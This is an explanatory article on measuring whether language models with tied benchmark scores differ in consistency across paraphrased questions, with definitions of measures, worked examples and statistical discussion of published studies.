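# Testing whether two language models with the same benchmark score differ in robustness to paraphrase

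## What the experiment asks and what it measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For instance, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. An evaluator sends each question to the model, checks the reply against the answer key and reports the share the model got right, which is called the headline score.

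A benchmark normally gives each question in a single wording, the benchmark wording, which papers also call canonical or original. But people ask the same question in many ways. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?". A rewording, or paraphrase, is any alternative wording that keeps the meaning and the correct answer. It is one kind of perturbation, which is any change that should leave the correct answer the same, including typos and added irrelevant text.

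A model is robust to paraphrase to the extent that its answers stay correct when the wording changes. The experiment tests whether two models with the same benchmark score differ in this robustness. The scores need not match exactly. In one comparison, Faghih and colleagues use pairs of models whose scores are within 3 points of each other.

### From one wording to many

A single wording is practical for benchmark developers because each model answers each question only once, and anyone can later give a new model exactly the same test. But the wording may suit one model better than another.

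The idea of checking a program by changing its input in ways that should not affect the output comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought it to language processing as the invariance test, part of a toolkit named CheckList. The test counts how often the output changes after such an edit. It doesn't require correct answers, because it only compares the system's outputs with each other. For example, swapping place names in tweets about airlines should not turn a complaint into praise, but one commercial sentiment classifier changed its output in 20.8% of cases.

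*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) calls for evaluating models on many prompts and points out that large benchmarks use one instruction template per task. The researchers reworded these templates for 39 tasks, leaving the questions unchanged, and tested 20 models. In the instruction to write a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" cut the accuracy of Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81%. These were small models on a trivial task, so current systems may not show swings that large. Still, one edit moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, so comparing models on one wording can be misleading. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed reporting the average over many instructions, or the best result for developers who will build a product around one fixed instruction.

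Later work examined individual questions rather than average scores. Lunardi and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions in the original wording and five paraphrases, and found that 15% to 30% of questions got more than one answer from the same model. Choi's *RoParQ* (2025) measures the spread of accuracy across three variants of each question, then averages those spreads over all questions.

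### Three differences behind a tied score

Two models that both score 70% may answer different questions correctly. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared the answers of many models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions; among models above 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they overstate how much the models' correct answers differ. They also don't measure the effect of rewording, since the prompts were fixed. But if two models succeed on different questions, one may keep more of its correct answers after paraphrasing simply because its questions were easier.

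Two models that tie on the original wording may also differ in average accuracy once the wording changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions and their paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*, an earlier paper by the same Maryland group. On a sample of 152 competition mathematics problems in their original wording, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model scored 80.7% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 81.1%. Averaged over all wordings, the smaller model fell to 73.5% and the larger rose to 82.3%. Part of that gap may come from the selection of questions, because the number counted in the results varied somewhat from model to model.

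Finally, two models can have the same score on the original wording and the same average across rewordings but differ in consistency, meaning how their correct answers are spread within each question. One model may answer a certain set of questions correctly however they are worded, while the other answers every question correctly in most wordings but none in every wording. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, reports a similar difference between two tasks rather than two models. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and judgements of logical validity. Results for each single question were more consistent on the table problems, where the differences were between questions, than on the logic problems, where more of the variation was within each question.

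However, a model can be consistent and wrong. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) measures consistency as the share of matching pairs among all pairs of answers that a model gives to one question under different prompts, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. On MMLU-Pro, two versions of Llama 70B had nearly the same consistency, 72% and 70.8%, but their average accuracy differed by 6.6 points. For comparing benchmark performance, it makes more sense to include correctness in the measure.

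### The measures

Suppose each question has its benchmark wording and *k* rewordings, so *k* + 1 wordings in all. For question *i*, let *a(i)* be the share of those wordings that the model answers correctly. With four rewordings, if the model answers four of the five wordings correctly, *a(i)* = 0.8.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Headline score, *H* | questions right in the benchmark wording ÷ all questions |
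| Accuracy on rewordings, *R* | right answers to rewordings ÷ all answers to rewordings |
| Accuracy drop | *H* − *R* |
| Paraphrase accuracy, *P* | average of *a(i)* over all questions |
| All-correct share, *S* | questions with *a(i)* = 1 ÷ all questions |
| Any-correct share, *L* | questions with *a(i)* > 0 ÷ all questions |
| Conditional flip rate, *F* | questions right in the benchmark wording but wrong in at least one rewording ÷ questions right in the benchmark wording |

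Papers use different names for these measures. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues call the all-correct share "strict accuracy" or "reliable capability". In their later paper, they call it the "reliable share", call the any-correct share the "latent share", and plot the whole distribution of *a(i)* as a "reliability curve". In *FormInv*, a study of reworded mathematical theorems, Thomas and Thomas (2026) call the all-correct share the "semantic consistency rate" and the conditional flip rate the "Conditional Inconsistency Rate".

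If some questions have more rewordings than others, the evaluator should compute accuracy for each question first and then average over questions. Otherwise a question with ten rewordings counts twice as much as one with five.

Some relations follow directly from the definitions. A question that the model answers correctly in every wording is also right in the benchmark wording, and a question right in the benchmark wording is right in at least one wording. So *S* can never exceed *H*, and *H* can never exceed *L*. The headline score is a point somewhere between a floor and a ceiling. The questions that count towards the conditional flip rate are those right in the benchmark wording but missing from the all-correct group, which gives

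*F* = (*H* − *S*) ÷ *H* = 1 − *S* ÷ *H*.

So when two models have the same *H*, the one with the higher all-correct share must also have the lower conditional flip rate. The two measures then express the same finding on different scales, and reporting both adds no evidence. They can rank the models differently only when the headline scores differ or when the evaluator computes the flip rate on a selected subset of questions.

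The all-correct share also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. Each extra wording is another chance to fail, so *S* can only fall or stay level as wordings are added, while *L* can only rise or stay level. A model with a 90% chance of success on each wording, independently of the others, would get all five right 59% of the time and all ten right 35%. All-correct shares from a study with five wordings and a study with ten are therefore not directly comparable.

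*Same Question, Different Answers* defines "flip rate" differently from the conditional flip rate in the table. The paper counts a flip when the original answer was right but the majority answer across the wordings is wrong. For the conditional flip rate, a single wrong answer to a rewording is enough. The same answers can therefore seem robust under one definition but not the other.

### Ten questions, two models

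For example, a benchmark might have ten questions, each with four rewordings. Two models both answer questions 1 to 8 correctly in the benchmark wording and miss questions 9 and 10. Model A answers every rewording of questions 1 to 8 correctly and misses every rewording of questions 9 and 10. Model B answers three of the four rewordings correctly for each of questions 1 to 8, and all four for questions 9 and 10.

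| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings right, questions 1–8 | 4 of 4 each | 3 of 4 each |
| Rewordings right, questions 9–10 | 0 of 4 each | 4 of 4 each |
| Headline score | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Accuracy on rewordings | 32/40 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 0 points |
| Paraphrase accuracy | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| All-correct share | 8/10 = 80% | 0/10 = 0% |
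| Any-correct share | 8/10 = 80% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Conditional flip rate | 0/8 = 0% | 8/8 = 100% |

The two models tie on every average in the table, but their errors are distributed differently. Model A gets each question either right in all five wordings or wrong in all five, so its results vary only between questions. Model B is right in four of the five wordings on each of the ten questions, so all of its variation is within questions.

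Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who asks once, in their own words, has an 80% chance of a correct answer from either. Model A is better when staff phrase the same request differently and need the same correct answer every time. Model B is better for a user who can try several phrasings and recognise a correct answer. It is also better with a majority vote over the wordings, because most of its answers are correct on each of the ten questions. For the same reason, its flip rate is 0% by the majority definition, compared with 100% by the stricter one.

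Real results contain a milder form of the cancellation in this example. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote across paraphrases. Their percentages correspond to 22 of the 385 questions changing from right to wrong and 22 changing from wrong to right. The model answered 65 questions correctly in the original wording, so it lost about a third of its correct answers while its score stayed the same.

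### The basic experiment

The evaluator chooses the main measure before any model has answered a question. With the ten questions above, an evaluator who chose it afterwards could make either model win. The evaluator then fixes the exact version of each model, the instruction that accompanies every question, any tools, and the decoding, which is the procedure for picking each next word. Many studies use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word. This reduces rerun noise, the variation in answers when the same input is sent again, though it may not remove it.

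The procedure for producing paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers* is fairly representative of current practice. GPT-4.1-mini followed instructions to change either the structure, such as by reordering clauses, or the tone, such as by making it more formal or casual. The researchers discarded candidates that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since a near copy tests very little. They then used a language model to judge whether the two versions were equivalent, and a separate classifier to test whether each implied the other. Human annotators agreed with this filter on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. This agreement is good, but some faulty paraphrases may remain, and a handful can matter when the difference between two models is small.

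Both models must receive the same questions, in the same wordings, inside the same instruction. They must also be compared on the same scored questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the number of questions behind the GSM8K results ranges from 870 for one model to 979 for another. Faghih and colleagues gave every model the same questions and wordings in their later paper. If an answer is missing or unreadable for one model, the evaluator needs a rule, set in advance, for whether to count it as wrong or remove the question for both models.

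How strictly to hold the instruction constant depends on the experiment's purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends identical scoring in every comparison but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best a model can do. An evaluator could tune an instruction for each model on separate questions and then freeze it, but any difference in robustness would then reflect both the models and their instructions, so it would support a weaker claim about the models themselves. For a first experiment, one shared instruction is simpler. In either case, the scoring rule has to be the same for both models and all wordings.

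The last step is to compare the two models on the same questions. For the all-correct share, the evaluator sorts the questions by which models answer every wording correctly, giving four groups labeled "both", "only A", "only B", and "neither". The difference between the two shares is the "only A" count minus the "only B" count, divided by the total number of questions. In the example, this is (8 − 0) / 10 = 0.8. Questions in the other two groups cancel out, so a paired test of whether the difference could be due to chance uses only the "only A" and "only B" counts. The unit of analysis is always the question, because the five answers to one question depend on each other (clustering) and provide less information than five answers to unrelated questions.

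## Near-tied models on six benchmarks

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih and colleagues, October 2026) reports six experiments. Each gave the same reworded questions to roughly twenty models, which allows about 190 pairwise comparisons. Many of the pairs had almost the same score, so the study is probably the most direct test so far of whether such models differ in robustness.

### Identical wordings for every model

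SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA are very hard for the models in the study. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can turn a request into a correct call to a software tool. The study ran between 18 and 21 models on each benchmark. They came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and OpenAI families, and the newest was GPT-5.4-Mini. In the main experiment, all of them answered without the extended reasoning that newer models can produce first.

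Every model received the same questions in the same wordings, and the team held the instructions, decoding and scoring fixed. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and other models checked that they kept the meaning. The team kept a wording only if every model answered it and the scorers could grade every answer, and kept a question only if it had at least five such wordings. These rules avoid a weakness of the team's earlier study, where the number of scored questions varied from model to model. However, one model's unreadable answer removes a wording for all the others, so the remaining questions may not be typical of the benchmark.

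| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Wordings per question | Headline score | All-correct share | Any-correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 21 | 618 | 7 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 21 | 471 | 9 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 21 | 902 | 7 | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 21 | 106 | 8 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| MMLU | 20 | 634 | 7 | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL | 18 | 600 | 10 | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |

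The wordings column gives the median over questions, and the last three columns give medians over models. On TruthfulQA, the typical model answers about half the questions correctly in the benchmark wording, but fewer than a fifth correctly in every wording. The median conditional flip rate is 65% on TruthfulQA, 23% on BFCL and 18% on GSM8K. These figures are only loosely comparable because the number of wordings differs across benchmarks. Most models fail nearly every SimpleQA question however it is worded, so SimpleQA gives little information about robustness, and the team left it out of the analysis of near-tied pairs.

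### Accessibility and the reliability curve

The paper's basic quantity is a question's accessibility, the probability that a model answers it correctly when the wording is chosen at random from all reasonable phrasings. Nobody knows the full range of reasonable phrasings, so the team estimates accessibility by *a(i)*, the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly. The average of *a(i)* over all questions is the paraphrase accuracy *P*, which the paper calls mean accessibility.

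The reliability curve shows how accessibility is spread over the questions. For any threshold *t* between 0 and 1, its height is

*C(t)* = questions with *a(i)* ≥ *t* ÷ all questions.

The curve starts at the any-correct share just above *t* = 0, never rises, and ends at the all-correct share at *t* = 1. The area under it equals *P*, because a question with accessibility 0.7, for example, counts towards the height at every threshold up to 0.7 and none above, so it adds 0.7 to the total before we divide by the number of questions. Two models with the same paraphrase accuracy therefore have the same area under their curves, although the shapes may be very different.

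Two further measures describe what happens when someone asks a question in *k* randomly chosen wordings. Access@*k* is the chance that at least one answer is right, and Reliable@*k* is the chance that all *k* are right. With *A(i)* for the true accessibility of question *i*,

Access@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *A(i)*)^*k*

Reliable@*k* = average of *A(i)*^*k*.

Access@*k* and Reliable@*k* both equal the paraphrase accuracy at *k* = 1. As *k* grows, Access@*k* rises towards the share of questions the model has any chance of answering correctly, and Reliable@*k* falls towards the share it is certain to answer correctly.

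The formulas need the true accessibility, and seven wordings give only a rough estimate of it, so the team counts combinations of the tested wordings for each question. Suppose a model gets six of seven wordings right. There are 21 ways to pick five of the seven, and six of them leave out the failed wording, so the question scores 6/21 = 29% on Reliable@5. Putting 6/7 into the formula would give 46%, but that method overestimates on average. The all-correct share counts the same question as a failure. An advantage of Reliable@5 is that it always refers to five wordings, even if some questions have seven and others ten.

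### Why equal averages produce opposite rankings

Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the paraphrase accuracy, *P*. Suppose someone asks a question in two wordings and gives the model one point if at least one answer is right and a second point if both are. The total is the number of right answers, which averages 2*P*, so the chances of earning each point must sum to 2*P*. In algebra, 1 − (1 − *A*)² + *A*² = 2*A*.

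If two models have exactly the same paraphrase accuracy, any lead in Reliable@2 is therefore an equally large deficit in Access@2.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one unchanged input. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models attempt 45 auditing tasks eight times each. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.2% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra 43.6%. The chance that two runs of the same task both pass was 0.33 for Sol and 0.29 for Astra, and the chance that at least one passes was 0.55 for Sol and 0.58 for Astra. Each model's two chances add up to twice its pass rate, 0.88 for Sol and 0.87 for Astra. Sol passed all eight runs on 18% of tasks and Astra on 13%, while Astra passed at least one run on 76% of tasks and Sol on 64%. With 45 tasks, these gaps amount to two tasks and five tasks, too few to establish that the models differ.

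For more than two attempts there is no exact sum, and the outcome depends on the shapes of the two curves. A two-question benchmark is enough to show the mechanism.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility of question 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Accessibility of question 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Access@2 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Reliable@2 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Access@5 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
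| Reliable@5 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Moving 0.4 of accessibility from question 2 to question 1 turns Model D into Model C. This raises the chance of five right answers out of five on question 1 from 8% to 100%. The same chance on question 2 was only 8%, so it can't fall far. The chance of at least one right answer in five falls overall, because it drops from 99% to 67% on question 2 and was already 99% on question 1.

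Model D's curve stays at height 1 up to the threshold 0.6 and then falls to 0. Model C's curve falls to 0.5 after the threshold 0.2 and stays there, so the two curves cross once. When two curves have the same area under them and cross exactly once, the model whose curve ends higher on the right differs from the other only by shifts of this kind, from less accessible questions to more accessible ones. Faghih and colleagues prove that this model is at least as good on Reliable@*k* and no better on Access@*k*, for every *k*. If the curves cross several times, shifts go in both directions and the ranking can depend on *k*.

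### Pairs with nearly the same headline score

On GSM8K, the paper compares four models whose headline scores lie within 2.8 points of each other. Their any-correct shares (questions answered correctly in at least one wording) are almost identical, but their all-correct shares (questions answered correctly in every wording) differ by up to 11.1 points, with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 13.7. On 902 questions, that is a net difference of about 100 questions. The curves separate only near the right-hand end, so the area between them is small and the average over wordings would differ much less.

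The 11.1-point gap is the largest among the four models, and the largest of several measured gaps tends to overestimate the true difference. That hardly matters here, because the gap is more than eight standard errors from zero.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows a larger version of the same pattern, again with repeated runs of one input. It ran 467 tasks that chain calls to software interfaces five times each. Across 19 models, the share of tasks with at least one success ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share with five successes ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. If the models were equally reliable, chance alone would spread them over about 7 points. Their mean success rates spanned 20.5 points, so they were not tied on average, but a test that allowed five attempts at each task would have made them look similar.

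Faghih and colleagues' wider evidence comes from all model pairs on the five benchmarks other than SimpleQA. Of these 973 pairs, 164 have headline scores within 3 points of each other.

| Among the 164 pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Median gap in headline score | 1.4 points |
| Median gap in all-correct share | 3.8 points (95% interval 3.4 to 4.5) |
| All-correct gap larger than headline gap | 143 pairs (87%) |
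| All-correct gap significantly different from zero | 89 pairs (54%) |
| More accurate model has the smaller all-correct share | 40 pairs (24%) |
| The same, with a significant all-correct gap | 16 pairs |

The 87% is weaker evidence than the count of significant gaps. The pairs were selected for close headline scores but not for close all-correct shares, so we should expect larger gaps in the second measure. To test each gap, the team repeatedly resampled the questions, recomputed both models' all-correct shares, and checked whether the resulting 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. If no pair truly differed, about 8 of the 164 intervals would exclude zero by chance, but 89 did.

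Among the 40 pairs where the ranking changes, chance would produce about four significant cases, and the study found 16. This is good evidence that a model can have a slightly higher headline score and still be less consistent. But it doesn't show that the more accurate model was less consistent, because the small lead may itself be noise, and in many of these pairs we can't say with confidence which model was more accurate. If two models differ in correctness on a fifth of the 634 MMLU questions, the standard error of their headline gap is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the median gap of 1.4.

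The reversals also occur mostly between models with close headline scores. Across all models, ranking by headline score and ranking by all-correct share give similar orders, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) between 0.83 and 0.93 depending on the benchmark. The headline score would seldom mislead someone choosing between a weak and a strong model.

The same model run at two different settings can form a near-tied pair. The team switched on extended reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3 and repeated the MMLU test. On average, the headline score fell only 3 points, from 70.1% to 67.1%, but the all-correct share fell from 51.6% to 40.6% while the any-correct share rose from 86.3% to 89.5%. On GSM8K, reasoning raised all three measures. Evaluators should therefore treat the reasoning setting as part of what defines the model. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra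 passed 23.6% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and 71.1% at the highest, and it ties with GPT-5.6 Sol only at the medium setting that Huang and colleagues used for both.

### Pairs with nearly the same paraphrase accuracy

Matching models on average accuracy over all wordings is a stricter starting point, because neither model is then more accurate overall. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs whose paraphrase accuracies differ by at most 2 points. In 62 of them (53%), one model is ahead on Access@5, which requires only one success in five, and the other is ahead on Reliable@5, which requires all five to succeed. The paper presents this as a main result.

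Part of that figure follows from arithmetic. If two models have exactly equal averages, Access@2 and Reliable@2 must rank them in opposite orders unless both measures tie. At five attempts the rule is no longer exact, but two different curves with the same area under them must cross, and a single crossing forces a reversal. We should therefore expect opposite rankings when models are closely tied, even if their averages differ by a fraction of a point.

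The figure is 53% and not close to 100% because most averages differ a little. With two attempts and a gap of 1 point in paraphrase accuracy, the more accurate model's leads in Access@2 and Reliable@2 must add up to 2 points, so the rankings are opposite only if one lead is above 2 points and the other is negative. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how close a tie the researchers require. A limit of half a point instead of 2 would probably have given a higher percentage from the same models.

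The size of the gaps is more informative. In 11 of the 118 pairs, the ranking reverses and both gaps exceed 2 points. Both gaps are statistically significant in 8 of those 11, and the curves cross exactly once in 10. In the other 51 reversals, at least one gap is too small to matter much to a user.

The largest case is LLaMA-3 8B against LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU, where their paraphrase accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other. LLaMA-3 leads by 10.0 points on Reliable@5 (95% interval 6.3 to 13.8) and trails by 9.3 points on Access@5 (5.8 to 12.8). Because the averages are so close, the two gaps are nearly equal and opposite, and they are better read as a single finding that LLaMA-3.1 spreads its correct answers over more questions and is less consistent on each.

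Even the results for this pair don't support a general statement about the two models. In the same group's July 2026 study, *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, where their headline scores were 28.8% and 30.9%. The newer LLaMA-3.1 had the higher all-correct share, 15.3% against 13.1%, and the lower any-correct share, 47.8% against 51.0%. Those differences are small enough to be noise, but they point the opposite way from the result on MMLU. The team later repeated identical inputs on GSM8K to measure rerun noise, but left out LLaMA-3.1 because the original answers came from a different version of the software that runs the model. Rerun noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points, since only 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed for the models the team did rerun.

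On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B have nearly equal paraphrase accuracy. GPT-5.4-Mini leads by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 (5.5 to 14.0) but trails by 6.8 points on Access@5 (2.8 to 10.8). The paper calculates the average number of attempts until the first success as 1/*A* for a question with accessibility *A*, which gives 1.92 attempts per solvable question for Qwen-3 1.7B and 1.50 for GPT-5.4-Mini. A developer whose software can detect a failed tool call and try again would complete more requests with Qwen-3 1.7B, but would need about 28% more calls. GPT-5.4-Mini is the safer choice if the software can't detect failed calls.

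### Many pairs, many chances to be wrong

Each of these intervals describes one pair. A researcher who examines 118 pairs and reports the most striking ones will find some differences that are due only to chance.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On real answers from six models of similar accuracy to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

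The 8 pairs with significant gaps in both directions seem to be weaker evidence than the double requirement suggests, because the two tests are far from independent. When the averages are tied, a gap in one measure nearly implies the opposite gap in the other. The rate of false double findings could therefore be almost as high as 5%, compared with 1 in 400 for independent tests. At that rate, chance could produce up to 6 such pairs among the 118, close to the 8 found. The pairs also share models, so one unusually consistent model can produce several of the reversals.

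The strongest individual results are better supported than the overall count. A Bonferroni correction for 118 pairs requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. Judging by the widths of the published intervals, both LLaMA gaps on MMLU pass, at about 5.2 standard errors from zero. GPT-5.4-Mini's lead in Reliable@5 on BFCL also passes, at about 4.4, but its deficit in Access@5 narrowly fails, at about 3.3. So at least one pair of models with the same average, and probably more, has a clearly different spread of correct answers, but 53% is a poor estimate of how often this happens.

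An evaluator who chooses two models and one main measure before collecting any answers runs a single test and doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. Someone who finds an interesting pair by searching a large table can treat the finding as a hypothesis and test it on new questions.

### Small average changes, frequent changes on single questions

In the July study, Faghih and colleagues measured the same instability in individual models. They gave 13 models reworded questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. A model's average accuracy over all wordings usually differed from its headline score by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3.

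Grades on single questions changed far more often. For up to 23% of questions, the grade of the answer to the benchmark wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. Such changes can mostly cancel out in a model's score. On TruthfulQA, the stronger GPT-4.1 lost 5.8% of the questions it had answered correctly in the benchmark wording and gained 13.5% of those it had missed. Because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones, this came to about 18 questions lost and 13 gained out of 405, and its score fell by only 1.2 points.

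Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500 and Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA are the two models that reach 23% in the main results. Qwen-3 1.7B's score stayed the same because its 22 losses and 22 gains cancelled out, but those 44 questions are only about half of the 89 that changed grade. Graders marked answers on the factual benchmarks as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The other 45 questions moved between incorrect and not attempted, which may matter to a user but doesn't affect accuracy.

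In the study's main results, models gave conflicting answers within up to 47.6% of the sets of wordings, with the maximum coming from Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K. That figure is uncertain because the appendix gives two different all-correct shares for this model on GSM8K, 22.2% and 46.1%, and the lower one implies mixed results on about 65% of questions. Either way, the instability is much larger than the model's 4.4-point drop in average accuracy. But the October data are the safer source for comparing two models' all-correct shares on mathematics.

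Faghih and colleagues graded every answer as right or wrong and counted the questions where the benchmark wording gave the opposite result from most of the wordings. For the median model, this happened on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions, 11.3% of MMLU questions and 3.4% of GSM8K questions. These differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in average accuracy. A small accuracy drop in both models is therefore weak evidence that they are equally robust.

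### Test wordings and real requests

Access@5 and Reliable@5 don't forecast what happens when people use a model, because the test wordings don't resemble a random sample of what people write. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them following set instructions, and the team gave every wording of a question equal weight. The team also filtered out rewordings close to the original, although real users may often phrase a simple question in nearly the same way.

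Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Say It Another Way* that when a model writes paraphrases without constraints, they follow a different distribution from real users' phrasing and can leave out some groups of users. They add that researchers rarely use real users' requests because privacy rules restrict access to large collections of them.

In both papers, Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on the instability that users would encounter. This is true of the all-correct share, which can only fall or stay level as wordings are added. It isn't necessarily true of how often a user gets a wrong answer, which depends on how common each phrasing is. Lower bounds for two models also don't determine the difference between them.

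Suppose a model fails a question only when the wording is formal. If two of ten test wordings are formal, its accessibility is 0.8 and the chance of five right answers in a row is 33%. If only one request in fifty is formal in actual use, its accessibility there is 0.98 and the chance is 90%. A second model that fails only on casual wordings could tie with the first in the test and do much worse with actual users. The October results establish that some near-tied models differ on this set of wordings. Estimating the direction and size of the difference for actual users would require weights taken from their requests.

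## Does robustness simply follow accuracy? Two studies of many models

Some evidence suggests that a model's headline score already shows how robust it is, which would make an experiment with reworded questions unnecessary. In the October 2026 study of six benchmarks, ranking all the models by headline score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by all-correct share. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it masters the task, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

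### The case against a separate experiment

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest dataset, IMDB, asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest, GPQA, contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question under 24 configurations, which combined two versions of the instruction template, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks words) and three noise conditions, such as a random string around the prompt. A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers matched.

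Nine models and six datasets give 54 pairs of accuracy and consistency. A straight line through them explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and its slope is 1.05, so each extra point of accuracy comes with about one extra point of consistency. A plausible explanation is that a question that is very easy for a model stays easy however someone presents it. On IMDB, however, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%, even though every model's accuracy was between 95% and 97%.

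Other studies have also found that robustness tended to rise with accuracy. On ToRR, a collection of ten datasets of questions about tables, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness across datasets. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, a paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues, covered 34 models and about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. Most models lost accuracy on the paraphrased questions, but their ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.79).

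This evidence is much less useful for comparing two models that are already tied.

### What a trend says about a tie

Judging by the published accuracies, differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy across the 54 data points, and differences between models on the same dataset account for the other 13%. So the 92.4% mainly reflects that models are more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science.

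If two models have the same accuracy, the line predicts the same consistency for both. Any difference between them is part of the scatter around the line, which accounts for the remaining 7.6% of the variance. The slope and the published accuracies imply that this scatter has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so the difference between two tied models would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Some of this is sampling noise, because each consistency figure rests on only 100 questions, but two tied models could still differ enough to matter to a user.

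Stable rankings have the same limitation. Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of models keep their order. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and tau is 0.9 when about 28 of those pairs swap order. On MMLU, 24 pairs had rounded accuracies within a point of each other, excluding six models that scored at chance level. Even if all 24 pairs swapped order after paraphrasing, tau would still be about 0.9.

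Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report an exception. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The line predicts a gap in consistency of about one point, and the actual gap was 22.

With 100 questions per model, a rough 95% interval for the gap is

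22 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 100) × 100 ≈ 22 ± 13 points,

or about 9 to 35 points. This formula treats the two sets of questions as unrelated, although both models answered the same 100. A paired comparison would be better, but it requires knowing on which questions only one model was consistent. Depending on that overlap, the paired margin could be anywhere from about 8 to 15 points, so the interval would exclude zero in any case.

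Each model made roughly 144 errors in 2,400 answers (94% accuracy), but the smaller model's errors were spread over more questions. BoolQ has only two valid answers, so when a model gives mixed answers to a question, at least one is wrong. The smaller model gave mixed answers to 44 questions and the larger to 22. The near-tied pairs in the previous section differed in the same way.

The BoolQ result is still one exception picked from 216 possible comparisons between pairs of the nine models on six datasets. A Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons would require a gap of about 3.7 standard errors, and this one is about 3.4. However, the same two models also differed on MMLU, where Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a 40% difference in robustness for a 6-point difference in accuracy. If that means 40 percentage points, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

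In the ToRR results, two models with nearly the same benchmark score are sometimes about equally robust and sometimes not. On FinQA, which asks questions about financial reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43%, with robustness scores of 0.56 and 0.57. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite this pair in support of their argument. But on WikiTableQuestions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2 72B scored 85% and 86%, with robustness scores of 0.61 and 0.75.

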